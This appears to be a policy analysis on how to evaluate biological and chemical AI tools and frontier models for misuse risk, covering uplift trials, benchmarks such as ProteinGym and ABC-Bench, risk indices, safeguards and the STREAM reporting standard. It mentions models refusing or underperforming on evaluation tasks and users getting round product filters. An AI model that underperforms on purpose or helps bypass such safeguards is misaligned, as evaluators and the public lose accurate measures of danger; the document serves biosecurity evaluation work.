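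Red teaming doesn't carry over easily from chatbots to biological design tools either. The Johns Hopkins Center says almost no biological models have safeguards, so testers usually have nothing to bypass. They could instead try to get the tool to produce a dangerous design. The Center generally advises against this because the tool could give them a harmful design that nobody had before, whereas a chatbot mostly makes existing information easier to find.

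### Do uplift trials suit design tools?

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security also doubts that uplift trials are suitable for testing biological design tools in isolation. Trials with chatbots have measured access to existing information, but the Center worries mainly that design tools could provide new information that makes the worst outcome worse. It is also unsure what would replace the usual control group, in which participants use only the internet.

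The EBRC wants the US government to give priority to uplift, which it defines as help with a given task. Under that definition, a test doesn't need novices or a comparison group limited to the internet. An evaluator could ask 20 protein engineers to make the washing-powder enzyme more resistant to heat, giving ten of them the new design tool and the other ten the best earlier methods. If the best enzyme from the group with the tool survived up to 75°C and the best from the other group up to 68°C, the tool would have raised the best result by 7°C.

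This trial has a sensible control group, but its result would be fragile. A ceiling depends on the best design in each group, so one lucky engineer could change it, whereas an average over ten people is more stable. The baseline would also change as the new tool became one of the methods everyone already had.

The Center emphasizes new information, but in the same response it asked NIST to drop the word "novel" from the definition of chem-bio models because it is hard to determine when a model's output is truly novel. This also makes it hard for an evaluator to tell whether a design adds a new danger. The enzyme trial avoids this problem by measuring designs' performance, since a design can outperform earlier ones whether or not it is novel.

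For safety reasons, though, the engineers in such a trial could work only on a harmless protein. Their success would predict success with a dangerous protein only if the two abilities are closely linked.

### What a low score on harmful outputs can mean

Batalis and Venkatram's example of protein stability suggests that a tool's skill with harmless proteins is closely linked to its skill with harmful ones, because the same physics applies to both. If so, a test on harmless proteins gives good evidence of how the tool would perform on harmful ones. But a test of harmful outputs alone becomes hard to interpret, because a tool that fails to produce a harmful molecule may be just as bad at producing harmless ones.

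Suppose two design tools both score 0.30 on a set of sensitive proteins, measured by rank correlation, but on ordinary proteins one scores 0.30 and the other 0.60. An evaluator who used only the sensitive set would report that the tools were equally safe.

The tool that scores 0.30 on both sets is weak at proteins in general, so its low score on the sensitive ones is not evidence of a safeguard. A later version with more general skill will probably score higher on them too, and the evaluator should therefore repeat the test after each upgrade. General weakness can't explain the low score on sensitive proteins for the tool that scores 0.60 on ordinary ones. Its developer may have left the sensitive proteins out of the training data, in which case adding them back would raise the score.

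High scores are ambiguous in the same way. Suppose instead that both tools score 0.60 on the sensitive set. If one also scores 0.60 on ordinary proteins, its skill is general, and restricting access to it would affect many researchers who don't work on sensitive proteins. If the other scores only 0.30 on ordinary proteins, its skill is specialized. A vaccine laboratory might have built it for good reasons, but restricting access to it would have little effect on other researchers.

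These readings assume that the two sets are equally difficult, but they may not be. If most tools score 0.20 lower on the sensitive set, perhaps because there are fewer similar proteins to learn from, then a gap of 0.30 is only 0.10 more than usual. The evaluator has to run several other tools on both sets to find the usual gap.

### ProteinGym and the two versions of ESM3

Batalis and Venkatram go too far when they write that any model able to stabilise a research protein and a medicine can "by definition" stabilise a toxin. All proteins obey the same physics, but a model learns from examples and may do badly on a family of proteins it has rarely seen. ESM3, a large model that generates proteins, showed a gap of this kind in an experiment, although with viral proteins rather than toxins.

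ESM3's developers reused ProteinGym, a suite of tests that measures how well models predict and design proteins. It includes 217 datasets from deep mutational scanning, in which a laboratory makes many slightly altered versions of a protein and measures how well each one works. In the "zero-shot" form of the test, a model must predict the effects of the alterations without special training for the task.

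According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, ESM3's developers compared two versions of the model, one of which was trained without sequences that resembled potentially concerning viral proteins. That version was worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, but the missing data did not unduly reduce its performance on other proteins.

Viral proteins may be harder than other proteins for every model. Comparing two versions also solves this problem, because both are tested on the same proteins. In an invented example, the full version scores 0.50 on both viral and non-viral proteins, while the filtered version scores 0.30 on viral proteins and 0.49 on the rest. Filtering lowered the viral score by 0.20 and the non-viral score by 0.01, so about 0.19 of the drop is specific to viral proteins.

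The experiment showed that leaving out data can weaken one ability while mostly preserving the others, and that an ordinary performance benchmark can detect this. It did not show that the filtered version was harmless. To judge whether the remaining ability is low enough, an evaluator needs a threshold as well as a drop in score. Predicting how a mutation affects an existing protein is also a narrower skill than designing a new one. The weakness may also be temporary, since the EBRC reports that researchers took only weeks to train Evo, an open genomic model, on the kind of viral data its developers had left out.

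The evaluation of Evo 2, a later version of that model, also reused ProteinGym, according to Pannu and colleagues. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI‑Designed Viruses Are a Test of Whether Biosecurity Can Keep Pace* reports that the developers left out viruses that infect people, animals and plants, and that the model performed poorly on proteins from human viruses. Yet researchers used Evo 2, among other models, to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and some of the designs worked in the laboratory. Like the tool that scored 0.60 and 0.30, Evo 2 therefore has real skill in general and a specific weakness, and a test on human viruses alone could not have shown both.

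Johns Hopkins suggests that NIST consider making such reuse a standard where possible. As a first step, it proposes using the tests on viral proteins, for which the data already exist, to evaluate every model that can generate sequences or structures.

If a model predicts which variants of a pathogen could escape a vaccine, a high score measures its value to both vaccine designers and an attacker. The Center accepts this and says that when a model could bring both large benefits and large harms, people will need a separate process to decide who may use it and how.

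### From lists of pathogens to capabilities of concern

ProteinGym covers only some abilities, so someone has to decide which others matter. Many biosecurity rules rely on lists of named pathogens. Pannu and colleagues recommend that evaluators test for capabilities of concern instead. They start from categories of laboratory research that already need a risk assessment under US policy, and give examples of AI capabilities that correspond to each, such as designing virus variants that can evade immunity.

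They argue that lists go out of date quickly, since biotechnology increasingly combines parts of different organisms, and that people may become less careful about threats that aren't listed. They concede that lists set clear boundaries that are easy to follow. Their earlier preprint, *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), also rejects asking whether a model helps with "bioweapons planning", because the question is ambiguous, omits some risks and is hard to apply to anything except a language model.

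Most of the capabilities the paper describes were still prospects when it appeared, and by its count researchers had fully realised and validated only one of the examples. The National Academies' report *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) likewise found that biological models had limited ability to predict how pathogens cause disease. Testing for abilities that models don't yet have is useful as an early warning. But if nearly every model scores close to zero, the test can't show which is closest to a threshold, so evaluators would also need easier tasks that lead up to the capability.

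Pannu and colleagues describe the capabilities they identify as generic and say that evaluators still have to turn each into tests for particular types of model, with thresholds and responses set in advance. Evaluators therefore still face some of the choices involved in making a list. For example, heat resistance is a general property, but an evaluator can only test how well a tool improves it by using particular proteins, and the choice of proteins will affect the score.

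Other respondents were less sure that anyone could specify the right capabilities. Batalis and Venkatram think it is still unclear which questions safety evaluations of chem-bio models should answer, because biological risk is hard to define. The EBRC wants thresholds that are specific enough to test but not so specific that they become an information hazard.

### Does one test work for a whole class?

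Johns Hopkins expects general methods to work within classes of biological model, and says evaluators could also group tests by capability. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) divides large biological models by their data into genomic, protein and transcriptomic models, the last of which analyse how active genes are. Genomic models all take DNA sequences, so an evaluator can give many of them the same tasks.

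*GENEB* (2026) applies one procedure to 40 genomic models across 100 tasks. It measures performance, not safety, but it is relevant here because it finds that overall rankings hide large differences between types of task. Suppose two models both average 0.60 over ten types of task. One scores 0.60 on every type, while the other scores 0.56 on nine of them and 0.96 on the tenth. If the tenth type is the sensitive one, the average hides the only result that matters for safety. One procedure can therefore serve a whole class of models if evaluators report a separate score for each capability.

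Models in the same class can also pose very different risks. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) focuses on tools that contribute materially to design, engineering, optimisation or experimental planning. It mostly leaves aside defensive and analytic tools, such as those for benign classification or quality control. A genomic model that classifies harmless samples may use the same kind of data as one that writes new genomes, but an evaluator has much less reason to test the classifier for dangerous designs.

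### More than a thousand tools

Even with a good test for each class, evaluators would have far too many tools to test. RAND Europe's search found 1,131 AI-enabled biological tools from 76 countries, according to Zakaria. If two people needed two weeks to test each one, testing them all would take 4,524 person-weeks, or about 100 years of work for one person.

Policymakers have often used the amount of computing power used in training to decide which chatbots need attention, because it predicts their capabilities fairly well. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* calls it an open question how far this holds for biological tools. Johns Hopkins points out that the most dangerous biological tools might be small models with one worrying ability, so someone has to look at what each tool does.

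For their Global Risk Index, RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, selected 57 advanced biological AI tools in eight categories and scored each on its misuse-relevant capabilities, maturity and availability combined. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* reports that 13 of the 57 were "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 were "Amber", meaning they needed case-by-case follow-up. The other 29 needed no immediate action. More than 60% of the Red tools (at least eight of the 13) are open source, so nobody can recall them.

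Thirteen of the 57 tools, or 23%, were high-concern, but applying that share to all 1,131 tools, which gives about 260, would not be a valid estimate. RAND selected the 57 because they were at the frontier, so the share among the remaining tools is probably different and could be much lower.

Such a rating is also expert review, not a measurement. Zakaria presents the index as a way to choose tools for deeper assessment, which could include interactive or computational tests. Johns Hopkins similarly suggests that reviewers screen models first, so that evaluators test only those that raise concern. At the rate assumed above, testing the 13 Red tools would take one person about a year. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends that NIST's AI centre lead evaluations of the most advanced design tools, including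 non-commercial ones. That would help academic groups that can't afford to run such tests themselves.

The ratings also go out of date. Most of the 57 tools had appeared within 18 months of the research, and NTI's review for spring 2026 found steady, incremental progress across biological tools. By the end of 2024, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience had advised the UK government to review the scientific literature periodically and consult experts.

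RAND concedes that existing assessments are mostly static. It is building an observatory that will use automated searches to find new tools and help experts decide which to review. It also plans a calculator that developers can use to rate their own tools, though it stresses that the rating won't certify a tool as safe. The calculator will suit small groups with no biosecurity specialist, but its ratings can only be as accurate as the developers' answers.

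A single composite score can hide why a tool is worrying. According to ThinkTankWeekly (2026), a separate RAND scoring tool from February rates the severity of a biological change and the technical skill needed to make it. Keeping the two ratings apart helps evaluators choose a test, because a severe change that only a few specialists could make calls for a test with specialists, while a less severe change that a novice could make calls for an uplift trial with novices.

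### Counting steps in an automated laboratory

One of the index's eight categories covers experimental design, simulation and automation. For a platform that runs experiments, the evaluator has to find out whether the physical work gets done. Batalis and Venkatram suggest checking the code the AI writes for the equipment, or counting how many steps of an experiment the platform completes.

The average number of steps a platform completes doesn't show how often it finishes the whole process. Suppose a platform needs ten steps to make and test an altered enzyme, and each step succeeds 95% of the time. If the steps are independent, the platform finishes in about 60% of runs (0.95^10). Another platform always completes the first nine steps and always fails at the tenth. It averages nine steps out of ten but never finishes on its own. If a person can do the last step by hand, every run finishes.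 An evaluator should therefore report which steps fail and how much skill a person would need to take over.

The EBRC suggests testing automated laboratories in a "digital twin", a simulated copy of the laboratory process, which would allow more complex scenarios with less physical risk. But a simulation includes only the faults its designers thought of. If they left out blocked pipettes, an automated laboratory could do well in the simulation and fail in the real laboratory.

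Safeguards are easier to test in automated laboratories than on a downloadable design tool, because an operator controls the equipment. In cloud laboratories, which researchers rent remotely, the operator can also check each order. A red team could place harmless orders that should raise questions and see whether anyone asks about them. Batalis and Venkatram add that evaluators could observe how ordinary users work with a platform, so that unusual behaviour is easier to recognise.

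The urgency of these tests is less clear. The EBRC told NIST that opinions vary on how worrying the combination of AI and automated laboratories is. It asked for research on present capabilities and likely timelines, informed by real or hypothetical case studies.

### How far the work covers chemistry

NIST asked about chemical and biological models together, but most of the work on specialised tools concerns biology. Johns Hopkins limited its recommendations to biological models. RAND's index has a category for the design of small biomolecules, but most of the others concern proteins, genomes, pathogens or the immune system. Tests for general-purpose models, such as DualChem, cover chemistry better.

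This is partly deliberate. Pannu and colleagues prioritize pathogens that can spread because an outbreak can grow without limit, whereas the harm from toxins and other agents that don't spread is self-limiting. That is a good reason to begin with pandemics, but an evaluator who ranked chemical models the same way would put nearly all of them at the bottom and would not learn which is the most dangerous.

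Evaluators could also reuse performance benchmarks in chemistry. Batalis and Venkatram note that models trained on toxicity data help researchers choose drug candidates with the fewest side effects. Developers of these models need to know how accurate the predictions are, so they have a reason to run tests that evaluators could reuse. As with proteins, the score would measure an ability useful for developing both safe medicines and harmful chemicals, and evaluators would need to compare performance on ordinary and sensitive molecules.

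Chemists would have to set new capability thresholds using chemical data, though. The EBRC warns that thresholds for protein models may not apply to models of small molecules. A rank correlation of 0.60 might be outstanding for one kind of prediction and routine for another.

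## Which version or combination of models does a result cover?

An evaluator has to say which system a result describes, and a model's name isn't enough to identify it. In August 2026, OpenAI had two models in use under the name GPT-5.6 Sol. ChatGPT Plus and Pro subscribers got a new version, while users of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, still had the July version. OpenAI distinguishes the two by month in *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), and it ran its biology tests on the August version instead of relying on the July results.

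Anthropic uses two names, Fable and Mythos, for the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training) with different safeguards. A product can also contain more than one model. When Fable 5 launched in June, it passed certain biology and chemistry requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), so anyone testing Fable 5 with those requests would have been grading Opus 4.8's answers.

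### What surrounds the model

A model's score also depends on how long it is allowed to work on a problem, which tools it has and how the test software presents the questions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) therefore plots results against reasoning effort, the amount of thinking the model does before it answers.

For the August version, OpenAI measured capabilities at maximum effort but ran safety tests, such as those on disallowed content, at the lowest effort, because most people use the model at that setting. Each choice is reasonable on its own, but Plus and Pro subscribers can raise the effort with a slider, which gives them a more capable model at a setting those safety tests did not cover.

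OpenAI describes the maximum-effort results as "an upper bound of capabilities" in one place and as "a lower bound" in another. Both can be true, because maximum effort should give the best score of the available settings, while better prompts, tools or further training could still raise that score. A reader who saw only the first phrase would think the tests had found the model's limit.

Internet access can affect a score for mundane reasons. While developing ABC-Bench, a set of biology tasks for language models with tools, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) noticed that models kept looking for a laboratory kit's manual but couldn't download it, although people could. The team put a copy where the models could read it, which kept a faulty web tool from affecting the score.

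The software that runs a test can change which model comes first. On Anthropic's old version of the Virology Capabilities Test, Opus 5 scored three points higher than Mythos 5, but on the updated version it scored four points lower. Anthropic doesn't regard these differences as meaningful, which seems right for gaps this small on 322 questions. Neither result is therefore good grounds for ranking the two models.

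Records of what a company tested can be unclear too. Anthropic writes in its summary for Mythos 5.1 that all evaluations in the section used the final snapshot. A few pages later, it explains that red-teaming participants generally used an earlier helpful-only snapshot, which also produced several of the automated scores. Anthropic considers the earlier snapshot representative, but outsiders cannot compare it with the final one.

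### Ability and product

Tests with safeguards reduced measure what the model can do, while tests of the finished product also reflect how well its safeguards work. Suppose a model with no safeguards can correctly answer 80% of a set of restricted questions, and the product's filters stop 95% of requests, regardless of whether the model can answer them. Users then get correct answers to 4% of the questions. If the developer loosens the filters so that they stop 90%, the figure doubles to 8%, although the model is no more capable. Someone who bypasses the filters can still get correct answers to 80%.

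The 80% figure shows the danger if the safeguards fail or someone steals the weights, while the 4% figure shows what an ordinary user currently experiences. A standard that required only one figure would leave out either the size of the danger or how well the developer has contained it.

In its response to NIST, the EBRC was particularly interested in uplift tests that compare models with and without their safeguards. It doubted that every developer would adopt safeguards. Uplift results could then show where society needs other protections, such as controls on equipment, materials and laboratory services.

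Evaluators often test something between the two. From 2 to 9 April 2026, SecureBio had access to two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's biological content filters switched off. The models could still refuse requests, as they had learned to do in training. The newer version refused nothing on the Virology Capabilities Test, so its score of 52.0% is a fair measure of its ability. But it refused so often on tasks involving protein design tools that SecureBio could conclude little from its remaining responses.

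SecureBio's figures don't describe the released GPT-5.5 either. The version it tested refused fewer harmful requests than GPT-5.4 on BioTIER, which tests whether a model refuses the right prompts. But the GPT-5.4 figure included that model's filters, so SecureBio drew no conclusion about how accurately the released GPT-5.5 would refuse. Even a helpful-only model may not show its full ability, since Anthropic found that its own occasionally refused or underperformed on a small share of biology tasks. Evaluators should therefore count refusals to check any claim that a model was tested without safeguards.

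### Models that work together

A language model can operate a design tool, explain one to a novice, or write instructions for laboratory equipment. Suppose a novice sets up an enzyme design tool correctly 5% of the time, and the tool, once set up correctly, produces a working enzyme 60% of the time, so the novice succeeds 3% of the time. If a language model can set up the tool correctly 90% of the time, the success rate rises to 54%. A test of the tool alone would give 60% in both cases, and a test of the language model alone might find that it can't design any enzyme. Neither result would show the increase from 3% to 54%.

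The EBRC told NIST it was worried that two design tools could each pass a safety evaluation and still pose a threat in combination. Researchers had already chained such tools together to improve their results. The EBRC wanted tests that compare the risk of the combination with the risk of each tool.

The Frontier Model Forum added that the threat models and bottlenecks for a combined system may differ from those for either model. In the enzyme example, the novice's bottleneck is setting up the tool, and it disappears once a language model does that job. The Forum recommended controlled studies of two situations: a language model that helps a person use a specialised model, and a language model that itself runs the specialised model. It also asked whether a language model could help someone gain access to a specialised model that its owner had restricted. In December 2024 it said that little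 threat modelling had been done on interactions among models.

RAND's 2024 red-team study tested what a language model adds to the internet. It did not test language models used with chem-bio models, the combination that worried the EBRC. The EBRC therefore read too much into the study when it cited it as evidence that language models did not yet seem particularly enabling in that combination.

SecureBio's ABLE comes closer, with one planning task and eight that follow the steps of a protein design project, in which a language model chooses tools, runs one and picks the best designs. When refusals were excluded, GPT-5.5 did about as well as other leading models, though SecureBio warned that few answers remained.

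Evaluators can't test every combination. The 57 advanced tools in RAND's index form 1,596 possible pairs, not counting combinations that include a language model or a third tool. An evaluator could instead give the strongest available language model one good tool for each capability of concern. The evaluator would need to report the tools and the date with the result, because a better design tool can make an unchanged language model more useful to an attacker.

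### What ABC-Bench measures

ABC-Bench is an example of a test of a whole system. Liu and colleagues, most of them at SecureBio, built it on seven principles. A benchmark should measure abilities that could contribute to serious harm while revealing as little dangerous information as possible. It should test models with tools, sample a range of abilities, and include tasks that match successive steps on a path to harm. Its scoring should be objective and fast enough to keep up with new models, and it should include scores from a precisely described group of people.

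In one of the three tasks, the model designs pieces of DNA for assembly into a longer sequence. In another, it writes code for a laboratory robot that handles liquids. The third is a design task with more obvious potential for misuse, and the team withheld its prompt. Software checks each answer against a list of criteria and gives partial credit. The team ran eight models ten times on each task and left refused attempts out of the scores.

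| Task | Mean human score | Models' mean scores | Models with a usable score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA design | 0.33 | 0.70 to 1.00 | 8 |
| Robot code | 0.20 | 0.51 to 1.00 | 8 |
| Dual-use design | 0.22 | 0.39 to 0.78 | 4 |

Liu and colleagues write that all eight models beat the median expert on all three tasks, but on the third task three models refused every attempt and a fourth refused about 90%, so the claim holds for only the other four. Those four did worse on the third task than on DNA design. The team says this is because the other two tasks draw on published methods, while the third requires a model to come up with its own.

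Leaving out refusals also affects the rankings. Claude Opus 4.6 scored a perfect 1.00 on DNA design, but it refused 58% of the attempts. Counting refusals as zero would cut its score to 0.42, well below the 0.94 of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which refused none. Leaving refusals out is better for judging ability, provided the refused attempts were no harder than the others, while counting them as zero is closer to what a user of that version would experience.

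### How good is the human comparison?

The experts had doctorates in relevant fields or equivalent industry experience, with at least one year of molecular biology or cloning and two years of programming in Python. They could spend up to five hours on a task and could not use AI. For each task, results from nine to 13 people counted.

The biologists were at some disadvantage because they had to write code, whereas they normally design DNA with dedicated software or by hand. Some lost marks through programming errors, and they also got no feedback between tasks. However, their instructions contained more hints than the models', and the team corrected simple slips such as wrong indentation before marking. The results are good evidence that models outperform many biologists at biology problems posed as programming, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they are weaker evidence about biologists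 using their usual tools.

For the robot task, the team also ran a physical experiment with a harmless commercial kit. OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote the code. A person loaded it onto the robot and passed back any error messages, but did not correct the code. All three attempts produced the intended DNA.

The model had a higher success rate in the laboratory than in simulation. The team suspects that in simulation the model did not always check its own work, whereas in the laboratory a person kept returning error messages until the code ran. The laboratory result therefore covers the model working with a person, who needed little skill for this part of the job. A test that gave the model one attempt and no error messages would have underestimated it.

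The main thing ABC-Bench adds to question-and-answer tests is that it can catch mistakes they would miss. A model can know how a procedure works and still write code that moves the wrong volume of liquid. SecureBio also saw GPT-5.5 reason well about biology but make indentation errors in its code. A small update that fixed those errors could raise the model's score without adding any biological knowledge.

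A high score still doesn't mean that a model can complete the path to harm. The three tasks leave out many of the steps, and all three can largely be done by writing code. Because the tasks give partial credit, a model that always meets four of five equally weighted criteria scores 0.80, but may never produce a working result if the fifth is essential. Multiplying the scores for successive tasks would therefore not give the chance of completing them all.

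Automatic marking can also be wrong about the biology. Anthropic plans to drop a SecureBio test similar to ABC-Bench's third task because its marking may reject some workable designs and accept others that would not work.

### Models that anyone can modify

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download the model, run it and change it. Two of the eight models tested in ABC-Bench, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5, are open-weight. They refused almost nothing and scored above the human average on every task.

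A product test means little for a fully open model. The EBRC notes that a user can remove a separate safety model from such a system, so the evaluator has to assume that determined users will work without filters. Later training can also restore abilities that the developer tried to leave out. The tested version is therefore only the first of many, and most later versions will come from people who have no agreement with the evaluator.

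A downloaded file of open weights stays the same, and a digital fingerprint can show that two laboratories have identical copies. An outside group could therefore repeat a test years later on the same model, which is impossible with a hosted model once the company withdraws it. But the original result would cover only that file. Since the developer can't take the model back, a standard should set a wider safety margin before release, with tests that allow for plausible modifications. Liu and colleagues also mention the option of keeping the most dual-use abilities out of widely available models and offering them to accredited researchers.

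### When a result lapses

A standard could require evaluators to identify the system precisely enough that someone else could tell whether it has changed. They would have to specify the exact version, the safeguards in force, the tools and internet access, the limit on effort or computing time, and any other models involved. How much of this they publish would depend on reporting rules, such as those McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose in *STREAM (ChemBio)*.

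The standard could also list the events after which a result is no longer valid. The table below assumes that the ability test ran without safeguards and the product test ran with them.

| Event | Ability result | Product result |
|---|---|---|
| The developer changes the weights | Lapses | Lapses |
| The developer loosens a filter | Stands | Lapses |
| The model gets new tools or a higher effort limit | Lapses, unless the test allowed as much | Lapses |
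| Someone finds a new way round the safeguards | Stands | Lapses |
| Another organisation releases a better design tool | Stands for the model alone, lapses for combinations | Lapses if users can combine the two |
| The evaluator finds a serious fault in the test | Lapses | Lapses |

On 22 September 2026, OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's scores on a health benchmark because it had misconfigured the original test. A reader with an old copy of a report may not know about such a correction. Scores can also change without an error. OpenAI takes its comparison figures for earlier models from recent versions of those models, so the figures may differ from those it published at launch.

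A lapsed result may still be correct, but nobody should use it to vouch for the current system without new evidence. This matters most for reassuring results, because after an alarming one the developer can extend the existing protections to the next version, as Anthropic does for CB-1. OpenAI treated the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol as "High" in biology and chemistry, like the July version, and applied the same safeguards, but it still needed new evidence that the model had not reached the next level, "Critical".

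### The cost of testing again

Retesting every update in full would be impractical. The wet-lab trial cost $1.9 million, and a company may change a product many times a year. SecureBio received two versions of GPT-5.5 during its eight days of access. Requiring a human trial for each update would either stop useful fixes, including those to safeguards, or push developers to call their updates something else to avoid the trial.

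Automated tests cost much less to repeat. At $200 a task, the 34 human results in ABC-Bench would have cost about $6,800, and the team can compare each new model with those results without paying the experts again. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) divides testing in a similar way. According to AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the company plans to use cheap "Scalable Evaluations" and, less often, rigorous "Deep Dives".

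That division can also hide a loss of rigour. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of preparedness, replied that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance". Automation speeds up the tests that software can mark, but it can't measure how novices would fare in a laboratory.

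Anthropic's reason for holding no uplift trials for Opus 5 reflects its general policy that it may omit them for models that "do not push the frontier". The policy lets the developer skip a test because it has predicted the result. A standard could call for inexpensive tests to support that prediction, followed by a full evaluation if scores rise by more than a set amount.

The evaluator should compare each update with the last version that had a full evaluation. Suppose a gain of more than five points triggers a new full evaluation, and each of five updates adds two points. If the evaluator compares each update only with the one before, none triggers a new evaluation, although the total gain is ten points. If the evaluator compares each with the last fully evaluated version, the third update triggers one because the gain has reached six points. The evaluator should also rerun the old version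 on the current test software to avoid mistaking a change in the software for a change in the model.

A trigger based on scores would miss changes outside the model, such as a new design tool, so a reassuring result also needs an expiry date, even if the developer has changed nothing. Six months would be a reasonable first guess for a leading language model with access to biological tools, and a year or more might do for a narrow classifier. Nobody has published evidence to justify an exact figure, so a standards body should expect to revise whatever it chooses.

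## What should an evaluation report disclose, and what should it withhold?

Readers can tell that a result no longer applies only if the evaluator disclosed which system it tested and how. A reporting standard requires that disclosure but leaves the choice of test open. If one developer gives its chatbot a multiple-choice quiz about enzymes and another asks its chatbot to find the mistakes in a purification procedure, readers can't rank the two chatbots from the reports. But a chemist can see that the first developer tested recall and the second tested troubleshooting, and will give less weight to a reassuring score on the quiz.

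According to Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), members of an international network of government AI institutes who met in San Diego thought report templates for outside evaluators could be useful, but they couldn't agree on how flexible the templates should be.

### STREAM

Since August 2025, chemical and biological benchmarks have had a detailed reporting standard called STREAM (A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports). Many developers call their model reports system cards. STREAM grew out of a checklist that Luca Righetti, one of its eight authors, had written for judging reports of such tests. The three lead authors extended the checklist separately, merged their drafts, and revised the result after comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

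McCaslin and colleagues set out 28 criteria in six groups.

| Group | Criteria | Example of what a report has to state |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Which scores would show that the model has, or lacks, a capability of concern |
| Test construction and scoring | 9 | Who wrote the answer key and whether anyone checked it |
| Elicitation | 3 | Which safeguards were active during the test |
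| Model performance | 3 | The average or best score, its margin of error and the number of runs |
| Baseline | 5 | Who the human participants were and how long they had |
| Interpretation | 5 | What evidence would have changed the conclusion |

The first and third groups would produce several of the caveats that the wet-lab trial needed, such as those about the threat model and the elicitation. The last group is the most ambitious. NAAIMES's *Best Practice Document* (2026), the institutes' guidance on automated tests, does not cover the interpretation of results. But under STREAM, a developer has to disclose how long its safety staff had to consider the results before release, and whether they had any important disagreements about them. The developer also has to predict how much better the model might perform over the next three to six months as people find better ways to use it. If it plans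 to publish the weights, the prediction has to cover the next 12 to 24 months as well.

Each criterion has a minimum and a fuller version. A report earns half a point for the minimum and a full point if it also supplies all or most of the rest. Some criteria are alternatives (for example, a report either gives human scores or explains why it has none), so no more than 23 would normally apply to one test.

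McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully meets every applicable criterion. They are right to require more than a high total. A report could earn 22 out of 23 points but omit that filters were blocking answers during the test, and then nobody could tell what the model's low score meant. Developers get half points for disclosures that are useful but incomplete.

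All the information has to be in the model report itself. If a benchmark's original paper gives experts' scores but the developer's report leaves them out, the developer gets no credit for them. This rule makes reports longer, but without it a reader would have to assemble the evidence from a dozen papers, some of which describe a different version of the test.

McCaslin and colleagues provide a three-page fill-in template to keep the work manageable. The first part covers what all of a developer's chemical and biological tests have in common, such as the threat models and the standard settings. The developer completes the second part once for each test. A developer that ran its tests properly should already have most of the information, so the main task is writing it down. McCaslin and colleagues also had five people score two real reports with a near-final version of the template, then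 clarified the wording where the scores differed.

### Reporting on studies of people

STREAM's criteria are for benchmarks, and McCaslin and colleagues warn that meeting them isn't enough for an uplift study. They offer separate, preliminary guidance for uplift studies, based on interviews with people who have run them. They also refer evaluators to the reporting rules for clinical trials, which deal with many of the same problems.

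The control group in an uplift study is supposed to work without AI, but search engines now include AI features, some of the web pages they find were written by AI, and participants can use a chatbot at home. Evaluators therefore have to report what they did to keep AI away from the control group and how well that worked. If the control group had some help from AI, the study will tend to underestimate uplift.

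Training can bias the result in the other direction. If only the group with the model gets a lesson in using it, and the lesson includes some biology, that group gains knowledge that didn't come from the model. People who share laboratory equipment can also contaminate one another's samples, and colleagues may swap tips.

A company may recruit its own employees for a study because they are available and have already signed confidentiality agreements, but these employees probably know more about technology than many attackers would. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that evaluators report whom they were trying to represent, how they recruited participants, and what size of effect the study could have detected.

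### One criterion, from inadequate to adequate

OpenAI's report on its model o3 shows how much can depend on STREAM's criterion for answer formats and scoring. If a developer wrote only "The model scored 59% on a virology troubleshooting test," that sentence would get no credit under STREAM, because readers wouldn't know whether the model chose from a list or wrote its own answers.

If the developer added that each question had several options and one correct answer, the report would meet the minimum and earn half a point. A reader could then work out how often a guess would succeed, but wouldn't know that the same test comes in a harder format.

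For a full point, the developer would also have to explain that SecureBio, which designed the test, recommends a format in which the model must identify every correct statement, and say why it used the easier one. Ideally, it would add that the model's score can't be compared with human scores from the harder format.

OpenAI reported that o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test in the one-answer format, so o3 seemed no better at virology. When SecureBio tested them in the format it recommends, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. With 322 independent questions, the margin of error for that difference would be about 7.5 points even if the two models had faced different questions, so the nine-point gain is probably real. The easier one-answer format may have hidden it. OpenAI had also used an early version of the test with slightly different questions, which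 could explain part of the discrepancy between the two sets of results.

OpenAI did disclose the format, and it couldn't have mentioned SecureBio's recommendation, which came out after OpenAI's report. It had also changed another benchmark from multiple choice to open-ended questions, and it explained that change clearly.

### What three developers disclosed in 2025

The o3 case comes from *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) by Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, who also co-wrote STREAM. They compared the reports on o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM. All three reports appeared between April and June 2025, before the standard was published, so the study shows what developers disclosed without its guidance.

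For most tests, two of the three researchers scored the report separately, then all three discussed the scores and settled disagreements, occasionally by a vote. Only one researcher did the initial scoring for Gemini. The researchers then sent their judgments to the companies' safety teams for comment.

| Report | Criteria at least partly met | Labelled confidence intervals for the virology test | Human scores for the virology test |
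|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 11 of 20 on one test, 8 of 22 on another | No | Yes |
| Claude 4 | At most 11 of 23 on any test | No | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | At most 5 of 19 on any test | Yes | No |

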